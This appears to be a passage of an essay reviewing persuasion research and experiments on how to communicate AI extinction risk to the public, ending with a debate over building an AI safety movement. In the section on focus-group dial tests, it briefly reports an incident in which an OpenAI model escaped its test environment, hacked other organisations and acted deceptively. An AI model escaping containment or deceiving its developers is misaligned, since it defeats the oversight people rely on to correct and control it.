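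Their follow-up in 2006, with 197 students, gave mixed results. When they asked about Iraq's weapons again, with a simpler article and question, the correction worked on conservatives. Another correction backfired. It said that tax revenue had fallen after Bush's first tax cuts, but 67% of the conservatives who read it believed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 36% of those who didn't read it. A correction saying that Bush had not banned stem cell research did little to change liberals' beliefs. The samples were also very small. If about half of the 33 conservatives in the first experiment read the correction, the doubling depends on the answers of about five people.

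In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected politicians' claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections clearly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported that an early version of the work had found one backfire in 36 issues, again on Iraq's weapons.

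*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed the research and concluded that the effect was not robust. Researchers had reported it almost entirely in subgroups, which varied from study to study, such as Republicans in one and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in another. Most of these studies also measured belief with a single question, which is unreliable. Backfires appeared in 37% of single-question measures but only 8% of those that used several questions.

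Repeating a false claim next to a clear correction seems to do no harm, although repeating it on its own makes people more likely to believe it. The same review examines a popular rule that campaigners should never repeat a myth, even to deny it, because repetition makes the myth familiar and familiar claims seem true. The rule goes back to an unpublished study of a flu vaccine leaflet, whose result later researchers could not reproduce. An effective altruist can therefore probably quote the accusation that the movement prefers "shrimp over families" while explaining why it is wrong.

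These experiments tested whether people accept facts. Someone can accept a corrected fact about AI and still oppose a law to regulate it, so Wood and Porter's result is more reassuring about fact sheets than about appeals for political support.

### Fear appeals

A fear appeal, such as a lung cancer warning on a cigarette packet, describes a threat and recommends a way to avoid it. The communication scholar Kim Witte argued in 1992 that people who believe they can do something useful try to control the danger, while those who feel helpless try to control their fear instead, by denying the threat or refusing to think about it.

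*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

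*Threatening communication* applies a stricter standard and finds less support for fear on its own. It includes only experiments that varied the threat and the advice separately and then measured behaviour, and six studies qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also felt able to respond (by 0.31 standard deviations), and advice changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71).

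The two analyses reach different conclusions about whether fear works without advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and intentions, which are easier to produce than changes in behaviour, and this may explain some of the difference. Six studies are too few to settle the question. Both analyses support combining a warning with advice on what to do.

Advocates of AI safety have a harder task than doctors. A smoker can quit, but an ordinary citizen who learns that AI might cause human extinction can't do anything comparable. They can easily write to a member of Congress, but they may doubt that it will help. Results from health campaigns therefore probably overstate how well a warning about existential risk would work, though researchers have also tested messages about AI directly.

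### Dislike of the messenger

People may also resent those who seem to behave better than they do. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat-eaters to list words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. Participants who expected vegetarians to look down on them chose harsher words. In a second study, participants who first imagined how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians lower than those who gave their ratings first.

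The participants in these studies imagined that vegetarians would criticize them, even though the vegetarians had said nothing. Effective altruists are likely to meet the same reaction. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child implies that most people in rich countries do something seriously wrong every day, and a person who pledges a tenth of their income may remind others that they have not. However, Minson and Monin measured what people thought of vegetarians, not what they ate afterwards, so someone may find vegetarians irritating and still eat less meat because of them.

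In a five-part study published in 2013, University of Toronto psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues found that negative stereotypes of feminists and environmentalists made participants less willing to associate with these activists or adopt the behaviour they promoted, according to Faunalytics' summary, *The Ironic Impact of Activists*. Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* reports that participants felt less motivated to help the environment when the appeal came from a "typical" environmentalist than when it came from an untypical one or from someone they knew nothing about.

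This comparison between messengers suggests that a stereotypical activist persuades less well than a stranger, but not that people would have done more for the environment if they had heard no appeal. The evidence is also limited. According to the University of Toronto, the environmental studies had only 140 participants, all Americans recruited online. Participants pictured activists as militant and eccentric, but Bashir stressed that she had studied how people see activists rather than what activists are like.

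Later research found more varied stereotypes of activists. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel (2023) compared stereotypes of activists from advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) concludes from the study that some stereotypes are positive and can help a movement. An audience may therefore be more receptive to the same argument when it comes from an advocate who doesn't fit their negative stereotype of activists. How activists protest also affects what people think of them.

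### How an average can hide a backlash

Most of the figures so far are averages, and an average can be positive even if the message drove some people away. Suppose that 80% of an audience moves 6 points towards a view and 20% moves 9 points away from it. The average change is

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 9 = 4.8 − 1.8 = 3 points.

Campaigners who looked only at the average effect would report a modest success. They might not notice that they had angered a fifth of their audience, and those people could vote, donate or campaign against them.

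In Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment, belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was 32 points higher among conservatives who read the correction than among those who didn't. Among everyone else, it was 9 points lower for those who read it. Conservatives were a quarter of the sample, so the average rose by only about one point. Without the breakdown by ideology, the correction would have seemed to have no effect.

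The same problem affects research on climate messages. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to examine whether telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change provokes reactance in conservatives. The messages had a small positive effect on average, but this doesn't rule out that they had the opposite effect on some conservatives.

To find such a group, researchers need some people who receive no message, because beliefs vary from one survey to the next even when nobody tries to change them. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate 21 false claims, such as that the yeast spread Marmite is mostly meat, and to rate them again three weeks later. In the first of their two experiments, belief in a typical claim rose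 by at least two points on an eleven-point scale for 13% of people who had read a correction and 24% of people who had read none. Without the second group, the increase in the first would have looked like a backfire. Corrections appeared to backfire most on the claims that people rated least consistently, so asking several questions about a belief helps researchers avoid mistaking noise for backlash.

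Researchers should also decide which groups to examine before they see the results. If they test 20 subgroups on which a message has no effect, about one on average will show a statistically significant effect by chance, using the usual threshold. This is a good reason to doubt backfires that appear among Republicans in one study and among people who follow politics closely in the next.

The sample must also be large enough. Suppose researchers measure support on a 100-point scale, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point loss in the hostile group, they need about 120 of its members who see the message and 120 who don't. As that group is a fifth of the audience, they have to survey about 1,200 people. Detecting a 3-point loss would take about 11,000. Nyhan and Reifler's first experiment included 33 conservatives, and a comparison among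 that many people would reliably detect only shifts of about 24 points or more.

These numbers apply only if researchers know who might react badly. If they don't, they can only check whether opinions are more spread out among people who saw the message than among people who didn't. In the 80/20 example, the standard deviation would rise from 25 points to about 25.7 if people's reactions did not depend on their earlier opinions. Detecting a difference that small would take around 20,000 people. Wood and Porter looked at conservatives and liberals separately, so they could rule out a large backfire in either group, but they could have missed one among a small number of unusually committed people.

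### Moral reframing

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who study political psychology, have tested a way to reduce resistance that they call moral reframing. A speaker using it argues for a policy by appealing to the listener's values instead of the speaker's own. American liberals tend to care most about fairness and preventing harm, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Most people who try to persuade their opponents still use the arguments that they themselves found persuasive.

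In a 2013 paper, Feinberg and Willer compared two messages in favour of protecting the environment. One described the harm people were doing to nature, and the other appealed to purity by describing filthy air and contaminated water. Liberals were more supportive than conservatives after the harm message, but the gap largely disappeared after the purity message because conservatives' support rose. In 2015 they reported similar results on other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when they read that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than when they read an argument about fairness. Liberals became more willing to support military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people escape disadvantage.

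These experiments compared arguments that people read once, with no opponent rebutting them, so they don't show how long the gains last in a real campaign. Still, people who think a policy serves only the other side's values may reject even the politest request to support it. The technique addresses that cause of resistance, which gentler wording does not.

Moral reframing can be honest, because a policy can have several good reasons behind it and a speaker can choose the one that matters most to the listener. An advocate who believes that an AI safety law would protect both children and the human species can truthfully mention children to a parents' group. A common objection is that reframing is insincere, since a speaker who talks about purity only to win votes is hiding their real reasons, and listeners who find out may stop trusting anything the speaker says. The objection is right about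 speakers who use arguments they think are false.

The harder case is an advocate who keeps quiet about extinction because it sounds odd. Listeners may then misunderstand what they are supporting, which is the loss of fidelity Vaughan worried about. They may also stop helping once a law protects children, even if that law does nothing about the danger the advocate cares about most. A reasonable test is whether the advocate would be comfortable if each audience read what he or she had told the other.

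### Backfire compared with plain failure

Persuasion seems to backfire rarely, at least when people hear facts, and failing to persuade is much more common. According to figures reported by Mind Hacks, Wood and Porter's corrections had no clear effect on 15% of issues among liberals and 17% among conservatives, but did not backfire on any issue in either group. Some of the corrections with no clear effect may have helped slightly, but too little for the experiments to detect.

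Even successful persuasion often wears off. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe people who accept a correction but later drift back to their old belief, and others who remember the correction but still reason as if the false claim were true. Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, writes in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that false beliefs usually survive for years after they are debunked. He now thinks preventing backfire is less important than aiming corrections at the right people and reducing the flow of false claims from politicians and the media, from whom people take cues about what their side believes.

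Persuasion probably fails to change minds even more often outside experiments, because study participants have agreed to read the material, while most people who come across an advocate's article or leaflet can ignore it.

The evidence is weaker on whether advocates put people off a whole movement. Researchers have shown that forceful wording makes people angry and that unpopular messengers persuade less, but these studies mostly compare one message or messenger with another rather than with no message at all. Advocates who avoid making factual claims for fear of a backfire are probably too cautious. Appeals are riskier when they tell people how to live or come from someone the audience already dislikes, though nobody has measured how often such appeals leave a cause worse off.

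## Experiments with messages about AI risk

A warning about AI can frighten people without persuading them to support a law, and those it does persuade may do nothing to help pass it. Researchers testing these warnings can ask people what they believe, how much they worry, which policies they favour, and whether they would sign a petition or write to a representative. They can also follow up a month later to see whether the effect has lasted, and ask what people now think of the speaker. Most tests so far have measured only beliefs, worries, policy preferences and intentions, usually within minutes of the message.

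The most effective message can depend on which outcome is measured. In an early experiment, a master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either nothing or one of three articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about reducing the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk most. After reading it, 9% of people rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. However, support for a federal agency to regulate AI was highest among readers of the hopeful article, who were more likely to think that regulation would work.

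All three articles increased support for the agency compared with reading nothing, but the differences between them could be due to chance. The student warned that the study tested too many things at once. It also used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles may explain the results. Still, the results are consistent with research on health warnings, in which fear worked better when combined with advice on what to do.

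### The first tests of extinction warnings

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested how news stories and videos affected people's views of AI risk. *Paper Summary* describes how Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 Americans and Dutch people items such as a CNN video of Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from participants guessing what answer she wanted.

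She also asked people, before and after, to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it. This figure doesn't subtract those who moved AI down. If people had reshuffled their lists at random, with a fifth moving AI up and a fifth moving it down, 20% would still have counted as more aware under the same method. The change in the average estimate is better evidence because rises and falls cancel out.

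One reader objected to counting fear as success and asked how to measure outreach "without implying that more terrified people is a good thing". Someone replying for the Observatory said that people have a right to know about the danger. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows whether frightened people go on to support useful policies.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample for their reasons and analysed the answers of the 342 people who disagreed. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems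 mattered more, and many named climate change. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction and 22% that it was not a threat yet, while only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Many of these people objected to the comparison with other dangers and might still have supported a law to make AI safer. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%). Rethink Priorities cautioned that people often don't know why they hold an opinion, so rewriting the statement to meet their objections might not change their minds.

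### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings do harm even when people believe them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls them speculative and says that job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power need attention now. It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. If public attention is limited, a person who worries about extinction may worry less about these harms.

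Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

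In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the rise was similar for catastrophe (0.25) but smaller for immediate harms (0.12), where it could have been due to chance. In all groups of that experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

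In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about every harm instead of one. Extinction headlines therefore probably don't make people care less about present harms, at least for the few minutes the experiments covered.

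*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as proof that the critics are wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the experiments tested individuals and so don't show whether concern about one risk draws funding and regulators' attention away from another. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, has to choose where to send them, even if each person can worry about both risks at once.

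Critics who make this argument about institutions also have to show that extinction warnings caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the warnings increased hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT increased investment in AI, and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction.

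### Rankings of everyday harms and extinction

Even if extinction warnings don't reduce other worries, they may be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages for each of six frames (the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes): jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing from four messages the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

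Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, the score for each message is

score = (times chosen as most persuasive − times chosen as least persuasive) ÷ times shown.

Of the six topics, jobs performed best and children came second. The three messages about children also varied least in performance. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

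The method forces people to choose, so they cannot call every message persuasive. But because each question produces one "most" and one "least", the scores average zero however good or bad the messages are. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, some would still have negative scores. Trippenbach and colleagues did not compare people who read a message with people who read none, so their test cannot support their suggestion that a popular movement about catastrophic risks might be "even counterproductive". In the Oxford experiment, which had a control group, reading about catastrophe made people more favourable to regulation.

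A frame's rank can also depend on a single sentence. One of the mental health messages said that AI had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked this message so much that it lowered the whole frame's score, which was about zero without it. The extinction frame was tested with three sentences, a small sample of what an advocate could say about extinction.

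Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The team took these explanations from other research and acknowledges that it has no direct evidence they apply to AI. Messages about jobs also call for care, because participants in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

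Extinction also ranked last in a later British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act, using an index rather than a percentage of people. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the essay doesn't break the signatures down by harm.

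The American test did not include the environment, so the two studies don't contradict each other about which frame is best. In both, extinction did worst among the frames tested. The essay is less reliable on trends. It says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey for their claim that this concern is steady at around 60%. Neither figure is good evidence that extinction warnings have made people less concerned.

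### Nearer dates and scientific agreement

A message about jobs can rank well without changing what people want from their government. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more worried than no forecast did, but had no effect on the policies they favoured.

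Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found that date more believable. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two of them. Menon and Zhang could therefore have missed small effects, but probably not large ones. Their result gives advocates reason to doubt that citing an earlier date will create urgency. It is consistent with the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend familiar harms rather than early dates.

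Advocates also often point out how many experts share their fears. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind this, people who learn that scientists agree on something become more likely to believe it, and then to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in *Science Communication* in February 2026, reports two experiments on AI. Messages about scientific agreement made people think more scientists agreed, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope. Both were linked to more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists could work well together, and hope mattered more among those who thought they could.

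The messages in these experiments promoted research into beneficial AI, so the results don't show that a warning signed by experts would work. They might worry an advocate who wants to slow AI down. Experts also agree less about extinction from AI than about the human causes of climate change. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children also did better when they described a risk than when they appealed to consensus.

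### An hour with one speaker

Short messages about extinction may do badly partly because the argument takes time to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

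About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something comparable rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

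People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The talk did not move the experts towards Soares's view, but two people are too few to show that experts find the argument weaker when they hear it at length.

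This audience was already far more worried than most people, since many had come to hear about a book with an alarming title. Polls had found that 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give answers that please him, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they disagreed. Their estimates would have had to fall by an average of 14 points to cancel out the rise among the 89 who answered both, so early departures probably don't explain the whole change.

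Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity. It could also mean that people feel sure after an hour with one persuasive guest. To tell the difference, Kestin and Soares would have needed to test whether people understood the argument and its main objections.

### Real incidents and credible speakers

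Engagious, an American research company, tested messages that combined AI's everyday harms with the risk of extinction. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

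In the first round, the script argued that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Before the second round, news emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Engagious called this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models, and replaced the executives' warnings with it in the second script. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

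The script that worked with all four groups started with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophes and finally specific laws. Conservatives accepted these laws more readily than "more regulation". In the second round, the script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Because several things changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants and had no control group, so its account is more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating an effect.

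The success of the Hugging Face story fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. They argue that viewers could imagine nuclear war because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. People had no comparable experience of AI catastrophe. An incident in which an AI system escapes and hacks a company is far less severe than extinction, but it gives people a real event to reason from.

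Specific victims may help for the same reason. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but stories about identifiable people increased it more than stories that used statistics. Participants found the stories about identifiable people more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues' message about the AI therapist did very badly even though it told a vivid personal story in a single sentence.

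Nobody has yet separated the effect of the speaker from that of the message. Engagious replaced the executives with an incident, so its result does not show whether conservatives would have believed the same warning from a general or a priest. A reader of Rethink Priorities' study suggested that too many of the people warning about AI were "nerdy white men". Rethink Priorities replied that American women supported regulating AI more than men did, which would be surprising if male messengers put women off. It agreed, however, that an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give random groups the same text attributed to different people.

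*Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal by a climate campaigner, calls for training people whom sceptical adults already trust, such as doctors and religious leaders. Its model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that studies what moves different parts of the public and shares its findings for free. The campaigner expects modest effects and doesn't claim to know which speakers would work best for messages about AI.

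### Who ran the tests

| Test | Participants | Comparison | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paper Summary* | 500 | Same people beforehand | Awareness-raising group |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Group that read no headlines | University researchers |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 | Group that read no forecast | University researchers |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Two advocacy organisations and a campaign agency |
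| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Same people beforehand | The speaker and the host |
| Engagious | Not given | Earlier script | Research company, client not named |

Advocates who tested their own strategies found that the strategies worked. Trippenbach's organisation wants to mobilise the public around everyday harms, and everyday harms came first in its study. Soares warns people about extinction, and the audience in his study with Kestin became more worried about it. This pattern doesn't mean that anyone distorted the results, and both teams describe their studies' limits openly. But advocates choose the wording, the audience and the measure of success, and each choice can favour the answer they expect.

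The two university teams had control groups and found smaller or more mixed effects. Menon and Zhang's null result is especially useful because advocates have little reason to publish one. Social Change Lab's interest in the outcome is harder to judge. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, asked for $52,750 to test messages and hold a workshop for practitioners, so the project was meant to help campaigners. But a researcher who wants campaigns to succeed also has reason to find out which messages fail.

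### The dispute over framing

The case for starting with everyday harms depends on salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. Many people favour regulating AI but rank it low among their concerns, so politicians can safely ignore the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They think anger about such cases could lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

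A focus on everyday harms also attracts people who reject the argument about extinction. A reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thought the risk was "massively overblown" and would not join a movement devoted to it, but would join one that dealt with the harm AI already does. The essay gives Britain's Online Safety Act as an example of a narrow concern leading to a broad law. Campaigning after the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content on Instagram, helped bring about the act, which gave a regulator powers well beyond the original case.

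Opponents of this approach reply that politicians may pass a law that deals only with the harm people complained about. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about children could end with age limits or parental controls for chatbots. Those would do nothing about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Even a law that requires safety tests can fail to address this danger, because testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether it deceives its developers.

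The two sides disagree about how many of the people who act on a message about children would ask for laws against loss of control. Suppose that such a message leads 100 of every 1,000 listeners to write to their representatives, and that a message about extinction leads only 30 to write, all of whom ask for these laws. The message about children then produces more letters asking for them only if more than 30% of the people who write in response to it do the same. Researchers have measured how willing people are to act, but not what they ask for.

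Engagious' focus groups suggest that this share could be high if advocates ask for the right law. Participants supported tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. To win support for laws that guard against extinction, advocates may not have to convince people that it is a risk. But agreeing in a focus group is easy, and these supporters might not fight for a shutdown rule if the industry offered them better parental controls instead.

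The other objection is that leading with harms to jobs or children is less candid when an advocate mainly fears extinction. As with moral reframing, this order can be honest if the advocate cares about those harms and goes on to discuss extinction. Starting with extinction can sometimes work too. The campaign group ControlAI used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

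Advocates who follow Engagious' order can mention both kinds of harm, provided people listen to the end. A speaker at a public meeting has time to move from jobs to a real incident and then to extinction, but a headline or a ten-second advertisement usually has room for only one of these.

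## Experts, officials or the public: choosing an audience and a channel

When warnings about different AI harms were tested on the British public, extinction came last, yet ControlAI used that warning to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians. A message that fails with one audience may work with another, especially one that has time to ask questions. Advocates with little money and few staff have to choose between these audiences, and some think building a popular movement would be a mistake.

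### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the researcher and writer Anton Leicht urged funders and AI safety organisations to keep away from attempts to start such a movement. He thought these attempts were well funded and likely to attract support, but likely to do more harm than good.

Leicht argues that experts don't yet know which laws would make AI safe, and that the answer depends on things that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to train models rather than run them. An earlier movement might have demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, or rules for any model trained with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations. Leicht considers both demands unworkable now. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand, but members of a movement often see dropping one as betrayal.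 The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one demand, and then could not move them on to another.

Supporters also can't tell whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits and show that each step serves the same purpose. Supporters of AI alignment have no similar measure of whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Some apparent victories could make things worse, for example if a company keeps a powerful model off the market but continues to use it internally.

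Leicht thinks other causes could easily take over such a movement. Arguments about losing control of AI don't draw crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big companies. Those concerns are easier to campaign on and might soon dominate the movement. Politicians could then satisfy its members with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

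Leicht also fears that organisers would discredit the public support that already exists. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He credits popular opposition, voiced by Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. A legislator who hears from 5,000 angry people takes them as a sign that many other voters feel the same, which matters more than the 5,000 votes themselves. If an organisation recruited them, the legislator has less reason to think so. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, also opposed the moratorium. Leicht says that only its small role, compared with Bannon's, kept the moratorium's supporters from using its involvement to discredit the opposition.

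Finally, a movement's missteps could damage expert groups. Most people know too little about AI safety to tell the organisations in the field apart, and some of those organisations share funders. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate.

He would rather support narrow groups that speak for particular people. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws on child sexual abuse material. Others could represent workers or artists. Such groups can stick to their own issue, and if one gets into trouble, people are less likely to blame AI safety organisations.

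The moratorium vote is weaker evidence than Leicht suggests. Once a measure is certain to lose, senators who like it have little reason to vote for it, so we can infer little from a 99-vote majority about what changed their minds. State officials also had their own reasons to resist losing power. Leicht quotes no senator who said they were swayed by how spontaneous the opposition was.

### The case for addressing the public

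Supporters of public campaigning had already answered several of these points in 2023. One of them, a campaigner for an indefinite global pause, distinguished the inside game of working within companies and governments from the outside game of public pressure. In animal welfare the two help each other. Food companies agree to modest reforms partly because more radical activists might otherwise break into farms and film the conditions. AI safety had little outside game, so AI companies had little to lose by refusing safety advocates' requests, such as access for independent evaluators.

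The campaigner also thinks a movement can tell legislators what a law should achieve and leave the technical details to specialists. The slogan "Pause AI" suits this purpose because it is short and hard to misread, while "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. The campaigner worries most about partisanship. If Trump adopted the slogan, his opponents might reject a pause simply because he wanted one.

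Another essay from 2023 argues that a movement will form whether or not experts help, because AI will frighten people and threaten their jobs, and that without experts no one will correct the movement's mistakes. This is a serious problem for Leicht's argument, which compares having a movement with having none. The essay's claim that the public is already persuaded is less convincing, since it is based largely on conversations with friends outside the technology industry, who may agree more readily than strangers.

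*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published by the news site Transformer in late 2025, examines both sides. It describes how fragile the inside game's successes were. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act soon after passing it in 2024. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests learning from the climate movement, in which very different groups cooperate because they all want to slow and reverse warming, but she is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a shared goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that allies with mistaken beliefs would overwhelm the specialists, and gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

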